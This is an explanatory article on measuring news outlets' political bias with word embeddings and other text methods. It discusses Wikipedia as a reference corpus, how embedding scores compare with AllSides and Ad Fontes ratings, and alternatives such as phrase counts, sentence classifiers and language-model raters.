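Even if Wikipedia had no slant, news would still be far from it, because the two kinds of text serve different purposes. A newspaper reports what a minister said yesterday, while an encyclopedia summarises the minister's career. *Recommended Practices* warns that classifiers trained to find biased wording in Wikipedia may respond to style in other text, and that differences between Wikipedia and newspapers are hard to interpret.

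In this invented example, genre and slant are perpendicular, so their squares add up to the squared distance.

| Outlet | Genre difference | Slant | Distance from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral broadsheet | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slanted broadsheet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Neutral tabloid | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The slanted broadsheet is only 8% further from Wikipedia than the neutral broadsheet, and the neutral tabloid is further away than either. If distance measured bias, the tabloid would rank as the most biased of the three because it is the least like an encyclopedia.

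One could try to subtract the part of the difference that all outlets share. Let x be an outlet's vector for some word, w Wikipedia's vector for it in the same space, and x̄ the average over all the outlets. The shared difference is x̄ − w, and subtracting it gives

(x − w) − (x̄ − w) = x − x̄

Subtracting the typical genre gap also cancels Wikipedia out of the measure, leaving the outlet's difference from the average outlet. The researcher might as well have left Wikipedia out from the start. The correction also doesn't remove the tabloid's extra distance, since other outlets don't share it.

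Matching articles by subject only partly solves the problem. A researcher could compare an outlet's articles about a strike with Wikipedia's article about the same strike. The subjects would be more similar, but the styles would still differ, and the comparison would leave out any subject that only one of the two covers.

### Wikipedia's own sources

News outlets are among Wikipedia's main sources for recent events. *Recommended Practices* points out that Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already published, so its choice of stories depends on theirs. An outlet that keeps reporting a story the others ignore will differ from Wikipedia, whether the story is a conspiracy theory or an exclusive.

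Wikipedia's editors also decide which outlets count as reliable, and English Wikipedia lists their judgements on frequently disputed sources. Its editors consider HuffPost reliable except on politics, and Forbes reliable only when a staff member wrote the article.

Yang and Colavizza's study of about 30 million citations from 2020 found that English Wikipedia's news sources were moderately liberal on average, according to The Signpost's *Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias* (2023). The lean remained after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability, so editors' avoidance of unreliable conservative sites doesn't fully explain it. But *Recommended Practices* notes that Yang and Colavizza could assign a political score to only 16.6% of the citations. Citing a liberal source also doesn't necessarily make an article's wording liberal, because editors may use the source's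 facts without its slanted language.

These facts suggest that an outlet may be close to Wikipedia partly because Wikipedia is based on it. When editors summarise an outlet's reports, they tend to keep its names for things and the facts it puts side by side, and word2vec learns from both. An equally fair outlet that editors rarely cite would then seem more biased. An outlet could also be close to Wikipedia because its reporters look things up there and repeat its wording.

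A researcher could easily test whether Wikipedia's citations of an outlet bring that outlet closer to the zero point. They could delete every Wikipedia passage that cites the outlet, retrain the vectors and measure the outlet's distance again, then do the same after deleting the same number of passages about similar subjects that cite other sources. If the distance grows more in the first case, some of the original closeness came from the citations. The effect may be small, because most of Wikipedia is about subjects far from the news, but it is likely to be largest for current politics, where measuring bias matters most.

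### Other reference corpora

According to *Recommended Practices*, no neutral body of text exists against which to judge Wikipedia. The same is true for newspapers, but some alternatives avoid particular faults of Wikipedia.

Another encyclopedia is the least helpful option. Britannica has the same genre gap and, on Greenstein and Zhu's measure, a similar slant. Conservapedia and Grokipedia set out to differ from Wikipedia politically. Elon Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with a promise to remove what he considers Wikipedia's "woke" bias. Choosing one of them over Wikipedia as the zero point, or the reverse, is itself a political decision. They are more useful for checking results. If an outlet's score changes sign when Grokipedia replaces Wikipedia, the sign shouldn't be trusted.

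Using reports from news agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press as the reference would remove most of the genre gap. Agencies also have a commercial reason to avoid offending either side, because they sell to outlets with different politics. But using their reports would make the circularity worse, because many newspapers print them word for word. A newspaper that fills its pages with agency reports would seem unbiased even if its own reporters are biased, so researchers would have to remove the agency text from every outlet first. Agencies also have national perspectives and their own habits in choosing stories.

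A group of outlets that people have rated as centrist could also serve as the zero point. But this brings back the human judgement that the method was supposed to replace, and comparing the results with the same ratings later would be partly circular. Such outlets also may not lie in the middle of the vector space. In the WEAT scores for 47 American outlets described earlier, the neutral group usually fell outside the range between the liberal and conservative groups. Those scores measure social stereotypes, however, and a political axis might place the neutral group between the other two.

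Using the average of all outlets as the zero point requires no outside text or ratings. It removes the genre gap, as the calculation above showed, but it also removes any bias that all the outlets share. If every newspaper in a country supported a war, that support would count as neutral. The researcher must also decide whether a national daily counts for more than a small website.

### What survives a change of reference

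Suppose a researcher scores four outlets on one fixed political axis, where positive means right, and then subtracts the reference's score. In this invented example, Wikipedia scores −0.12, a news agency scores 0.00, and the four outlets average +0.12.

| Outlet | Score on the axis | Relative to Wikipedia | Relative to the agency | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
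| B | 0.00 | +0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| C | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| D | +0.48 | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.36 |

Each reference makes a different outlet look unbiased. B appears right-leaning, neutral or left-leaning, depending on the column. The average is also sensitive to which outlets are included. Without D, it would be 0.00, and B would replace C as the neutral outlet.

The order of the outlets and the differences between them are the same in every column, with D 0.60 to the right of A. A researcher can therefore defend the claim that D is to the right of A on this axis without showing that Wikipedia is neutral. Ratios, however, depend on the reference. D is 2.5 times as far from zero as C when the reference is Wikipedia, and 4 times as far when it is the agency.

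This holds only if the axis stays fixed. If the researcher builds the axis from the reference's vectors, or aligns every outlet's space to the reference, changing the reference can also change the scores in the second column, and therefore the differences.

Plain distance is even more sensitive to the choice of reference, because it has no sign. Ignoring the signs in the table, the order from least to most biased is A, B, C, D with Wikipedia as the reference, but C, B, A, D with the average. Replacing Wikipedia with another reference can therefore change the ranking, even if every outlet's text and every setting stay the same.

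Comparisons over time also need a fixed reference. On Greenstein and Zhu's measure, Wikipedia's average slant went from −0.18 in 2003 to −0.07 in 2010. An outlet that stayed at zero would have been 0.18 to the right of Wikipedia in 2003 and 0.07 to the right in 2010, so it would seem to have moved left by 0.11. Using a single dated copy of Wikipedia for all years prevents this.

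## Do the scores agree with human ratings of outlets?

Signed scores agree fairly well with human ratings of which way American outlets lean, with a correlation above 0.7 in the best test. That test doesn't apply to an outlet's plain distance from a neutral corpus, which nobody seems to have compared with human ratings across a range of outlets. Signed scores can also reach a correlation of 0.7 if they separate left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones but don't correctly rank the outlets within each group.

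### The strongest positive result

Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, analysed 27 million news and opinion articles published between 1975 and 2019 by 47 outlets popular in the United States. They compared the scores with human ratings using only the articles from 2015 to 2019, which number over 10 million. That averages more than 200,000 articles per outlet, nearly twenty times as many as in the earlier test of social stereotypes, which also covered 47 outlets.

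They trained a separate word2vec space on each outlet's articles, using 300-dimensional vectors and a ten-word window. They chose the version that predicts a word from its neighbours because it did slightly better than skip-gram on standard tests. The outlets' vectors performed about as well as popular pretrained ones on similarity and analogy tests, so these scores come from much better vectors than the word2vec scores in the stereotype test did.

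In each outlet's space, Rozado and al-Gharbi built six political axes.

| Axis | Words at the two ends |
|---|---|
| Ideology | Terms such as "conservative" and "right-winger", against "liberal" and "left-winger" |
| Party | Names for Republicans and Democrats |
| Presidents | US presidents since the Second World War, by party |
| Senators | Senators in office in March 2020, by party |
| Journalists | 35 influential journalists on each side, from a Politico list |
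| Public figures | Influential conservatives and liberals, from lists in The Telegraph |

The axis scores described earlier place political words on an axis from bad to good. Rozado and al-Gharbi did the reverse and placed good and bad words on a political axis. They took 526 words for personality traits, each with a positive or negative label, and calculated

score = correlation between the words' labels (+1 or −1) and their cosines with the axis

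Suppose the axis points from conservatives to liberals, and an outlet's cosines are 0.06 for "honest", 0.02 for "kind", and −0.04 for both "lazy" and "cruel". Their correlation with the labels is 0.94, so this outlet favours liberals very consistently. Like WEAT's effect size, this score doesn't measure how strongly an outlet favours one side. It can be calculated without alignment or a reference corpus.

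Left-leaning outlets tended to associate positive words with liberals and Democrats and negative words with conservatives and Republicans, and right-leaning outlets did the opposite. The correlation between the scores and AllSides' ratings of the outlets was above 0.7. It was substantial on all six axes, although each axis used different words.

Rozado and al-Gharbi tried 19 lists of positive and negative words. They presented the results from the list of personality traits because its scores correlated slightly better with the human ratings. Choosing a list this way exaggerates the agreement, but the exaggeration must be small here because the other 18 lists gave similar results. The results also held when they used other organisations' ratings instead of AllSides'.

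### What the associations might mean

A group's name will be closer to negative words if an outlet often describes the group as suffering, but also if the outlet calls it dishonest. To separate the two, Rozado and al-Gharbi searched 357 pairs of clearly positive and negative antonyms, such as "unselfish" and "selfish", for those whose direction best matched the political axis. In left-leaning outlets, the negative words on the conservative side included "dishonest", "hostile" and "unfit", and in right-leaning outlets, those on the liberal side included "incompetent", "crooked" and "wicked". Most of these words describe bad character, so the scores probably reflect criticism more than sympathy for victims.

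But the criticism may not come from the outlet itself. In one prominent left-leaning outlet, "illegal" was strongly associated with conservatives. Rozado and al-Gharbi note that this could be because the outlet often links conservatives with illegal acts, or because it reports that conservatives oppose illegal immigration. They warn against reading much into any single association.

They also consider it a fundamental limitation that nobody knows where the neutral point lies. Outlets that AllSides rated as centrist had milder associations than left-leaning outlets, but in the same direction. Perhaps these outlets lean left, or perhaps Republicans produced more bad news about themselves in those years. The correlation with human ratings can't show which explanation is right. It can support the order of the outlets but not the zero point, because adding 0.1 to every outlet's score would move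 some outlets across zero without changing the correlation.

News agency reports also complicate the comparison. They showed mildly left-leaning associations, and outlets on both sides reprint them. Rozado and al-Gharbi suggest that these reprints may hide some of the bias in right-leaning outlets' own articles.

### Plain distance is still untested

None of this validates distance from Wikipedia as a measure of bias. If AllSides rated five outlets −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, a perfect measure of distance from neutral would give them 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Its correlation with the ratings would be zero, because outlets at both ends of the political range would have high distances. To test a distance measure, researchers would have to compare it with how far each rating is from the centre, which is not the comparison Rozado and al-Gharbi made.

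The closest studies don't test whether embedding distances for outlets agree with human ratings. *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles* used distances between embedding spaces, but it compared words instead of outlets and found no clear link between distance and bias. The study in which five users ranked articles tested a count of listed words. *It's All Relative* (2023) found that articles from centre outlets had lower average bias scores than articles from outlets on the left or right. This is the right kind of comparison because its scores have no political direction, but they come from a trained model, not from a distance between embedding spaces.

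If outlets far from Wikipedia were also found to be far from the political centre, angry language could explain it. In *News source bias and sentiment on social media*, Knutson, Hsu and colleagues (2024) analysed about 30 million Twitter posts by 182 American news sources from 2011 to 2020. Sources with stronger bias in either direction posted more content with intense negative emotion, and the share of such posts was about 11 percentage points higher for the most biased sources than for the most balanced ones. Encyclopedia articles contain little angry language, so angrier outlets could be further from Wikipedia, which would make distance correlate with rated bias. A calm outlet that slants its news through its choice of stories would still have a low score.

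### What a correlation of 0.7 can hide

With only 47 outlets, the correlation itself is uncertain. The usual calculation converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7 and n = 47, z is 0.87 and the standard error is 0.15. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.82. This assumes that the outlets are independent, but some of them print the same agency reports, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

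A correlation of 0.7 is high for social science, but it leaves a lot of room for mistakes about particular outlets. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, then at this correlation they rank two randomly chosen outlets in the same order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The mistakes may also be concentrated among outlets with similar politics. Suppose human raters give half the outlets −1 and the other half +1. The scores of the left-wing outlets average −1 and those of the right-wing outlets +1, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each camp. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have one of √(1 + 1), and the covariance between them is 1, so

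r = 1 / (1 × √2) = 0.71

This matches the published result, although the scores contain no information about which left-wing outlet is further left.

More detailed ratings don't remove the problem. Suppose the raters divide the left-wing outlets equally between −2 and −1 and the right-wing ones between +1 and +2, while the scores stay the same and are unrelated to these finer distinctions. The correlation is still 0.67. If all the left-wing outlets had one score and all the right-wing outlets had another, the correlation would be 0.95. A measure that only separates left from right can therefore correlate almost perfectly with a scale that has several steps.

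The correlation also depends on which outlets are studied. If a researcher studied only moderate outlets, with ratings and average scores of −0.5 and +0.5 and the same standard deviation of 1 inside each camp, the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, even though the measure hadn't changed. Adding a few strongly partisan websites to a sample can easily raise the correlation.

Rozado and al-Gharbi's scores do somewhat better than the two-camp example, since the centrist outlets had milder associations than the left-leaning ones. But this shows only that the scores can roughly separate three groups. Correlating the scores with human ratings among left-leaning outlets alone would be a more direct test, but it would need many more outlets. With 20 left-leaning outlets, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.66.

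### How organisations rate outlets

The ratings are also measurements, and the three best-known American organisations make them in different ways.

AllSides puts outlets into five categories, from Left to Right. *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) describes how AllSides rated outlets at about the time of the ratings that Rozado and al-Gharbi used. In blind surveys, readers from across the political spectrum rated articles without knowing which outlet had published them. In other cases, one or more AllSides editors reviewed the outlet's content and what other media had reported about its politics. AllSides often used this second method for an outlet's initial rating, so some of the ratings may reflect an outlet's reputation as well as its articles.

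AllSides also lets visitors vote on its ratings, but these only prompt a review. AllSides considers the votes open to bias because voters can see the outlet's name, its current rating and how other people voted.

In its editorial reviews, AllSides uses a scale from −6 to +6 and counts anything from −2.99 to −1.00 as Lean Left. An outlet at −2.99 is therefore in the same category as one at −1.00 but not one at −3.00. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, quotes an AllSides employee who calls the five-point scale "inherently limited" for this reason.

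AllSides (2026) has since introduced another method, in which six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, each assess 15 headlines and 7 articles. The first outlet it rated this way was The Bulwark, which moved from Lean Right to Left, three steps on a five-point scale. The articles that reviewers marked as left-wing criticised Donald Trump. The change may be partly due to the new method, but it also shows that reviewers can treat criticism of Trump as left-wing regardless of the writer's views on taxes. An embedding axis built from politicians' names would probably also place such criticism on the left, while one built from words about economic policy might not.

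Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and combines the ratings into a score for each outlet. Its bias scale ran from −42 to +42 when Knutson and colleagues used it. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, rate an article separately, then compare their scores and may adjust them. This discussion can correct careless errors, but it also makes the three final scores dependent on one another. The organisation has rated about 94,600 articles and programmes from some 4,770 sources, an average of about 20 each, though the most popular sources have several hundred.

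Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives a scale from −10 to +10 and requires at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories. Since January 2025, its formula has been

bias = 0.35 × economic ideology + 0.35 × social ideology + 0.15 × balance of news reports + 0.15 × bias of editorials

Suppose an outlet promotes moderately left-wing economic and social views, at −5 each, but its news reports are balanced and its editorials fair. Its score is −3.5. Another outlet has centrist views, but its news reports and editorials strongly favour the left, at −7.5 each. Its score is −2.25. Most people would call the second outlet's journalism more biased, but its score is closer to the centre because ideology makes up 70% of the score. The primary editor has the final say on every rating.

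All three organisations rely on small samples, and Ad Fontes chooses articles for their prominence on an outlet's website. An embedding space weights every word equally, whichever article it comes from, including agency reports that few people read. This is one reason a good text measure might not match the ratings very closely.

### How far the ratings agree

Despite these differences, AllSides and Ad Fontes mostly agree. Knutson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of ratings for 126 news sources. The two-camp problem applies here too, since part of that agreement comes from both raters telling left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones.

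There is less evidence about Media Bias/Fact Check. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) compared its hand-coded ideology scores with ratings retrieved in July 2026 and found correlations of 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check for seven outlets and 0.95 with Ad Fontes for eight. Since both organisations' ratings correlate this closely with the same scores, they probably agree with each other. But with only seven outlets, the confidence interval around 0.92 runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Ad Fontes Media* also describes Ad Fontes's ratings as "generally within the ballpark" of its own.

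Two sets of ratings can rank outlets in a similar order but disagree about which ones fall below a given cutoff. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news quality, not political slant. The correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. On a scale from 0 to 1, one set placed 80% of its websites below 0.6, while Ad Fontes placed 29% of its websites there, partly because the two had rated different websites. A study's count of "biased" outlets could likewise vary widely depending on which organisation's ratings it uses.

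Errors in the ratings explain little of the gap between Rozado and al-Gharbi's correlation of 0.7 and a perfect correlation of 1. The AllSides and Ad Fontes ratings have a correlation of 0.89 with each other. If both measure the same quantity with equally large, independent errors, a perfect measure of it would have a correlation of √0.89 = 0.94 with either. Correcting for these errors raises 0.7 only to 0.7/0.94 = 0.74. The rest of the gap must come from errors in the embedding scores or from differences in what the scores and the ratings measure.

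But the errors may not be independent. Rozado and al-Gharbi cite a 2008 study by Baum and Gussin in which people judged the bias of the same news content differently depending on whether it was labelled CNN or Fox. If raters at two organisations know an outlet's reputation, they can make the same error and so agree with each other. A blind survey avoids this, but AllSides doesn't base all its ratings on one.

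Word2vec doesn't use an outlet's reputation, so the label effect probably didn't create the correlation of 0.7. The effect is more likely to have lowered the correlation, for example by keeping an outlet's rating unchanged after its coverage had changed.

Spinde and colleagues warn that ratings of bias may reflect the raters' political affiliations more than the article, and that their quality depends on how representative the raters are. They recommend supplementing ratings with objective criteria, such as biased language. Since researchers also use ratings to check text measures, neither can serve as the final authority on the other.

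### Evidence from surveys

Embedding scores can be checked against public surveys, which don't depend on rating organisations but usually cover people instead of news outlets. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared ready-made embeddings with surveys of beliefs about various kinds of people, on 17 dimensions of meaning. On average, the embeddings matched the surveys closely, but they matched much better on some dimensions, such as gender, than on others, such as race. Joseph and Morgan were highly confident in the embeddings only for the most salient biases.

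Party conflict is prominent in American news, so this result makes it more plausible that embeddings can distinguish a Democratic outlet from a Republican one. It gives less reason to trust them on subtler differences, such as how two conservative newspapers treat trade unions.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) found no reliable relationship between the WEAT scores of embeddings and the bias of systems built on them, such as hate speech detectors. This is a reason not to use WEAT to predict how biased such systems will be, but it doesn't show whether embeddings accurately describe the text they were trained on.

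### Is agreement with ratings enough?

Rozado and al-Gharbi think agreement with human ratings is enough to validate the overall scores, though not individual associations. No body of neutrally reported events exists to serve as a standard, so human perception is the obvious alternative. Their result also doesn't depend on a single word list, since it was in the same direction for all six sets of political words and all 19 lists of positive and negative words.

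This is good evidence compared with similar work. Of the 17 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only one fully established that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same thing. Twelve had partial evidence and four had none.

Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that correlation with human labels is not sufficient, because even a correlation of 0.7 can come entirely from a third factor. Their example is a toxic-language detector that agrees with human labels because both the detector and the people wrongly treat African American dialect as toxic.

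In news, quotations could be such a factor. Suppose right-leaning outlets quote Republican politicians more often. These politicians praise their own party and attack the Democrats, so "Democrats" moves closer to negative words even if the reporters add nothing of their own. If the share of Republican quotations correlates at 0.875 with the score and at 0.8 with the human ratings, it accounts for a correlation of 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7 between the score and the ratings. Among outlets that quote Republicans equally often, the score would then be uncorrelated with the ratings.

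Using six axes and 19 word lists doesn't protect against this, because all the scores for an outlet come from the same articles, and the quotations would affect every axis and list. Choosing whom to quote is itself a form of bias, so the score could still be a fair measure of an outlet's overall partisan slant, though a poor one of how its reporters word their own sentences.

Word frequency is a less defensible third factor. Van Loon and colleagues found that their scores for anti-Black bias matched outside measures of prejudice until they controlled for how common the names were. A similar control for outlets would be the relative frequency of the words at the two ends of each political axis. If the scores still correlated with AllSides ratings after this control, the case for them would be considerably stronger.

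Another reason for caution is that much simpler methods also agree with human ratings. In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) mapped about a hundred newspapers using only the frequencies of phrases in about a million articles, and the map agreed well with human classifications. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) took phrases favoured by one party in Congress and counted them in a million articles published by 48 outlets between 2017 and 2023. Outlets that AllSides rates as right-leaning tended to use Republican phrases, and those it rates as left-leaning tended to use Democratic ones.

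These results support the view that an outlet's politics leaves clear traces in its text. But agreement with ratings is weak evidence for embeddings in particular, because many features of the text differ between the two political camps. To show that embeddings add something, a researcher would have to show that embedding scores outperform phrase counts on the same outlets.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A score that correlates with AllSides ratings should give a reasonable guess at how AllSides would rate a new American political website, even if the reason for the correlation is unknown, as long as the website resembles those already rated. The same score could fail for a British newspaper, because the parties differ and the third factor may have no connection with politics there.

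Trends over time need separate evidence. Rozado and al-Gharbi also used their scores to trace bias from 1975 to 2019, and found that left-leaning outlets had increasingly associated Republicans and conservatives with negative words. The AllSides ratings were from 2019, so they can't confirm a change since the 1970s. If a scandal pushed every outlet's score 0.1 to the left in one year, the correlation with the ratings would stay the same, but a graph of the scores over time would show growing bias. Rozado and al-Gharbi mention a similar possibility, that left-leaning outlets were responding to a Republican Party that had become more extreme.

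## How could outlet bias be measured better?

Bias is easier to measure when the texts being compared cover the same subject, such as two articles about the same event, or an article and a neutral version of it. Having a large language model rate each text's political lean has so far produced the closest agreement with human raters. None of these methods fully solves the problem of deciding what counts as neutral.

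### Comparing articles on the same story

If two outlets report the same court ruling, a difference between their articles can't come from one outlet's greater interest in courts. *It's All Relative* uses this idea to train its model and to score outlets.

To train the model, the researchers collected 895,957 pairs of Wikipedia article versions, from before and after an edit whose comment mentioned neutrality. Both versions have the same subject, so the model can't rely much on topic to tell them apart. The researchers read 100 such edits and agreed that 82 had reduced bias.

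The model gives each text i a score sᵢ and estimates the probability that it is more biased than text j as

P(i more biased than j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so nobody has to decide how much bias makes a text "biased". The researchers cite evidence that people agree more often about which of two texts is more biased than about whether a single text is biased.

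The scores come from word vectors. Let t be the sum of the vectors of all the words in a text, scaled to length 1. Then

s = tᵀWt + b·t

where the program learns the matrix W and the vector b from the pairs. The second term gives each word a fixed contribution, and the first adjusts it to the subject of the text. "Poorly", for instance, adds about ten times as much bias in an article about a baseball player as in one about hydrogen storage, where it describes how something burns.

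With ready-made word2vec-style vectors, the model picked the more biased version in 77% of new pairs. One of the researchers got 74% right on a sample of 100, and counting words from Wikipedia's list of words to watch was right 63% of the time.

To score outlets, the researchers took 6,448 news articles that AllSides had grouped into 2,781 stories. They removed agency reports that other outlets had reprinted, kept only stories with at least one article from a centre outlet, and ranked the articles within each story by bias. An outlet's score is its average percentile across stories. For example, an outlet scores 50 if its article is more biased than three of the four others on one story (a percentile of 75) and one of the four others on the next (a percentile of 25).

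Reuters had the lowest average score among the outlets shown. Openly partisan sites, such as Daily Kos on the left and Townhall on the right, scored very high, and the New York Times and CNN were in between. The Washington Examiner was an exception, scoring low even though AllSides rates it as leaning right. The researchers read its articles and found that it gave more coverage to certain views without using loaded words.

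The model learned what Wikipedia's editors tend to remove, and the words with the highest bias scores include "impressive", "superb" and "horrible". An article written in dry prose will therefore score low whatever it leaves out. Reuters probably scores low partly because of its news-agency style. An outlet's percentile also depends on which other outlets cover the same stories. An outlet that mostly covers the same stories as Daily Kos and Townhall will rank as less biased than an equally biased outlet that mostly covers the same stories as Reuters.

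Ranking within stories can't detect which stories or facts an outlet left out, but a newer system can help with both. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) groups each day's articles by event. It links two articles if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, treats three or more linked articles as an event, and uses a language model to correct the groups. It then groups the factual sentences within each event in a similar way. Researchers can use these groups to find which events an outlet ignored and which widely reported facts it omitted. Cosine similarity's sensitivity to topic is an advantage here because it only has to find texts about the same thing.

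### Comparing an article with a neutral version of itself

Some articles have no counterpart in another outlet. For such cases, Li and colleagues propose having a language model write the counterpart. The model rewrites the article to remove its slant but keep its subject, and the researcher scores both versions in the same way and subtracts:

Ĉ = f(e_obs) − f(e_base)

Here e_obs is the vector of the original article, e_base is the vector of the neutral rewrite, and f is the scoring function. Suppose f is an axis score from hostile (negative) to sympathetic (positive), and an article about the arrest of several immigrants scores −0.30. If the rewrite scores −0.25, because words about crime lie towards the hostile end, the article's own slant is only −0.05. One could also measure the distance between the two vectors. The rewrite would then replace Wikipedia as the reference, with the advantage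 of being a news article on the same subject.

Li and colleagues haven't tested this method, and its main weakness is that the model's rewrites can themselves be biased. If they lean left by 0.05, every article will seem 0.05 further right than it is. This error cancels out when outlets are compared, as long as it is the same on every subject. But if the rewrites lean left on immigration and not on taxes, an outlet that writes a lot about immigration will seem further right than one that writes about taxes, even if the two are equally biased.

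Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested a related task in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asking nine language models to summarise 1,000 news articles from different political perspectives. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, judged the results and labelled 92% to 97% of the commercial models' "centrist" summaries as centre. This is encouraging, but the models may simply share an idea of what sounds centrist. A rewrite that aims for the political centre may also tone down well-supported criticism, which would make an accurate article look slanted by comparison.

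The rewrite may also change the style. If the model turns a tabloid's short, lively sentences into long, dry ones, the difference between the two versions will reflect style as well as slant. A researcher could check this by rewriting agency reports, whose scores should hardly change. Li and colleagues also recommend varying the instructions for the rewrite to see whether the results hold. Omitted facts remain a problem because they are missing from both versions.

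A simpler suggestion from the same paper is to replace names with placeholders before computing the vectors. Since names were so common among the words that differed most between HuffPost and Breitbart, this could remove a lot of irrelevant distance. Another option is to remove topic from the vectors themselves. If t is a direction of length 1 that predicts an article's topic, subtracting

x′ = x − (x·t) t

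leaves a vector with no component along it. The researcher repeats this with new directions until the vectors no longer predict the topic. This requires articles with topic labels, and it also removes any bias that lies along the same directions.

### Comparing one word across outlets

Embedding regression narrows the comparison to a single word. Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023) developed it in *Embedding Regression* for questions such as how Republicans and Democrats differ in their use of "immigration". As in the noise calculation earlier, each occurrence of the word gets its own vector. A regression then explains these vectors by where they came from:

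yᵢ = β₀ + β₁ outletᵢ + β₂ topicᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the vector of occurrence i, outletᵢ is 1 for one outlet and 0 for the other, and topicᵢ is, for example, 1 for crime stories and 0 for political ones. Each β is a vector, and the length of β₁ measures how differently the two outlets use the word within the same topic. A permutation test can show whether β₁ is longer than expected by chance.

Suppose both outlets use "immigration" the same way within each topic, with an average vector of (0, 1) in crime stories and (1, 0) in political ones. If 80% of one outlet's uses and 20% of the other's are in crime stories, their overall averages are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), which are 0.85 apart. If the regression includes topic, β₁ is zero.

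This approach needs no alignment, and the researcher can control for any feature of an article they record, but not for unrecorded ones. Controlling for topic also hides gatekeeping bias, such as an outlet mentioning immigration mainly in crime stories. The researcher still has to choose which words to test, and the length of β₁ needs the noise correction described earlier.

### Counting phrases

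Researchers can also measure bias without word vectors. D'Alonzo and Tegmark mapped about a hundred newspapers based on how often each one uses certain phrases. They first deleted all direct quotations, so the counts reflect the journalists' own words. This avoids the problem with quotations described earlier, but it also hides any bias in whom a newspaper quotes.

They sorted the articles by topic with existing software and listed the 10,000 most common phrases of up to three words for each topic. They dropped phrases that came almost entirely from one newspaper, such as the names of its journalists, and ranked the rest by how much they reveal about which newspaper printed them. They then screened the top 1,000 by hand. The model that usually fitted best estimates how often phrase i occurs in newspaper j as

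N̄ᵢⱼ = exp( Σₖ wₖ Uᵢₖ Vⱼₖ ), summed over three axes k

where Uᵢₖ is the phrase's position on axis k, Vⱼₖ is the newspaper's position, and wₖ is the weight of the axis. The first axis mostly reflects how common the phrase is and how much the newspaper publishes, and the other two reflect preferences. In articles about the Black Lives Matter protests, "riots" occurred 0.97 times per article in the conservative PJ Media and 0.02 times in the New York Times. The program placed PJ Media towards the same end of an axis as "riots", and the New York Times towards the same end as "protests", without being told which newspapers were left-wing.

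The outlets' positions on Black Lives Matter correlated at 0.90 with their positions on abortion. The two subjects share little vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the axis is political. Military spending produced a different axis, from outlets that criticise the establishment to those that support it. On that axis, CNN was right next to Fox News. A single distance from Wikipedia would mix the two kinds of bias.

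The main weakness of counting phrases is that it doesn't show whether the writer uses them approvingly. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, was rated as right-leaning because it often uses the word "socialism", which right-wing outlets use as an insult. Breitbart's frequent mentions of "defund the police", presumably to mock the slogan, moved its rating to the left. D'Alonzo and Tegmark also warn that the method may separate newspapers by subject, such as business and sport, instead of by politics. They tried to prevent this by splitting broad topics into narrower ones.

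### Classifying sentences

Another approach is to train a classifier on sentences that experts have labelled for bias. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (2025) trained RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on BABE, a collection of such sentences from the news. This classifier outperformed an earlier one that had received extra training for this kind of text. The paper's stated limitations are the size of the dataset, the range of languages and the restriction to single sentences.

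The obvious score for an outlet is the share of its sentences that the classifier flags, but errors distort this share. If p is the true share of biased sentences, h the share of biased sentences that the classifier flags, and m the share of neutral sentences that it flags by mistake, the flagged share is

q = p h + (1 − p) m

Suppose h is 0.8 and m is 0.2. An outlet with 10% biased sentences has 26% flagged, and one with 20% has 32% flagged. The second has twice as many biased sentences but looks only slightly worse. Solving the equation for p corrects this:

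p = (q − m) / (h − m)

The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every outlet. If a tabloid's style causes the classifier to flag 30% of its neutral sentences as biased, a tabloid with 10% biased sentences will have 35% flagged and a corrected score of 25%. To prevent this, researchers need some expert labels from each outlet they want to score.

Averaging bias estimates over sentences can work well for whole articles. *It's All Relative* also trained a sentence classifier on Wikipedia text and averaged its estimates over each article. This method picked the more biased version of an article 76% of the time, almost as often as the ranking model did.

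### Asking a language model

Large language models can judge whole articles, including whether the writer uses "socialism" as praise or as an insult. Haider and colleagues have OpenAI's GPT-4o analyse each article's political lean and then rate it on an 11-point scale between Democratic and Republican, without telling it which outlet published the article. When the model rated the same 50 articles five times, the ratings correlated at 0.99 on average, and 35 articles got the same rating every time.

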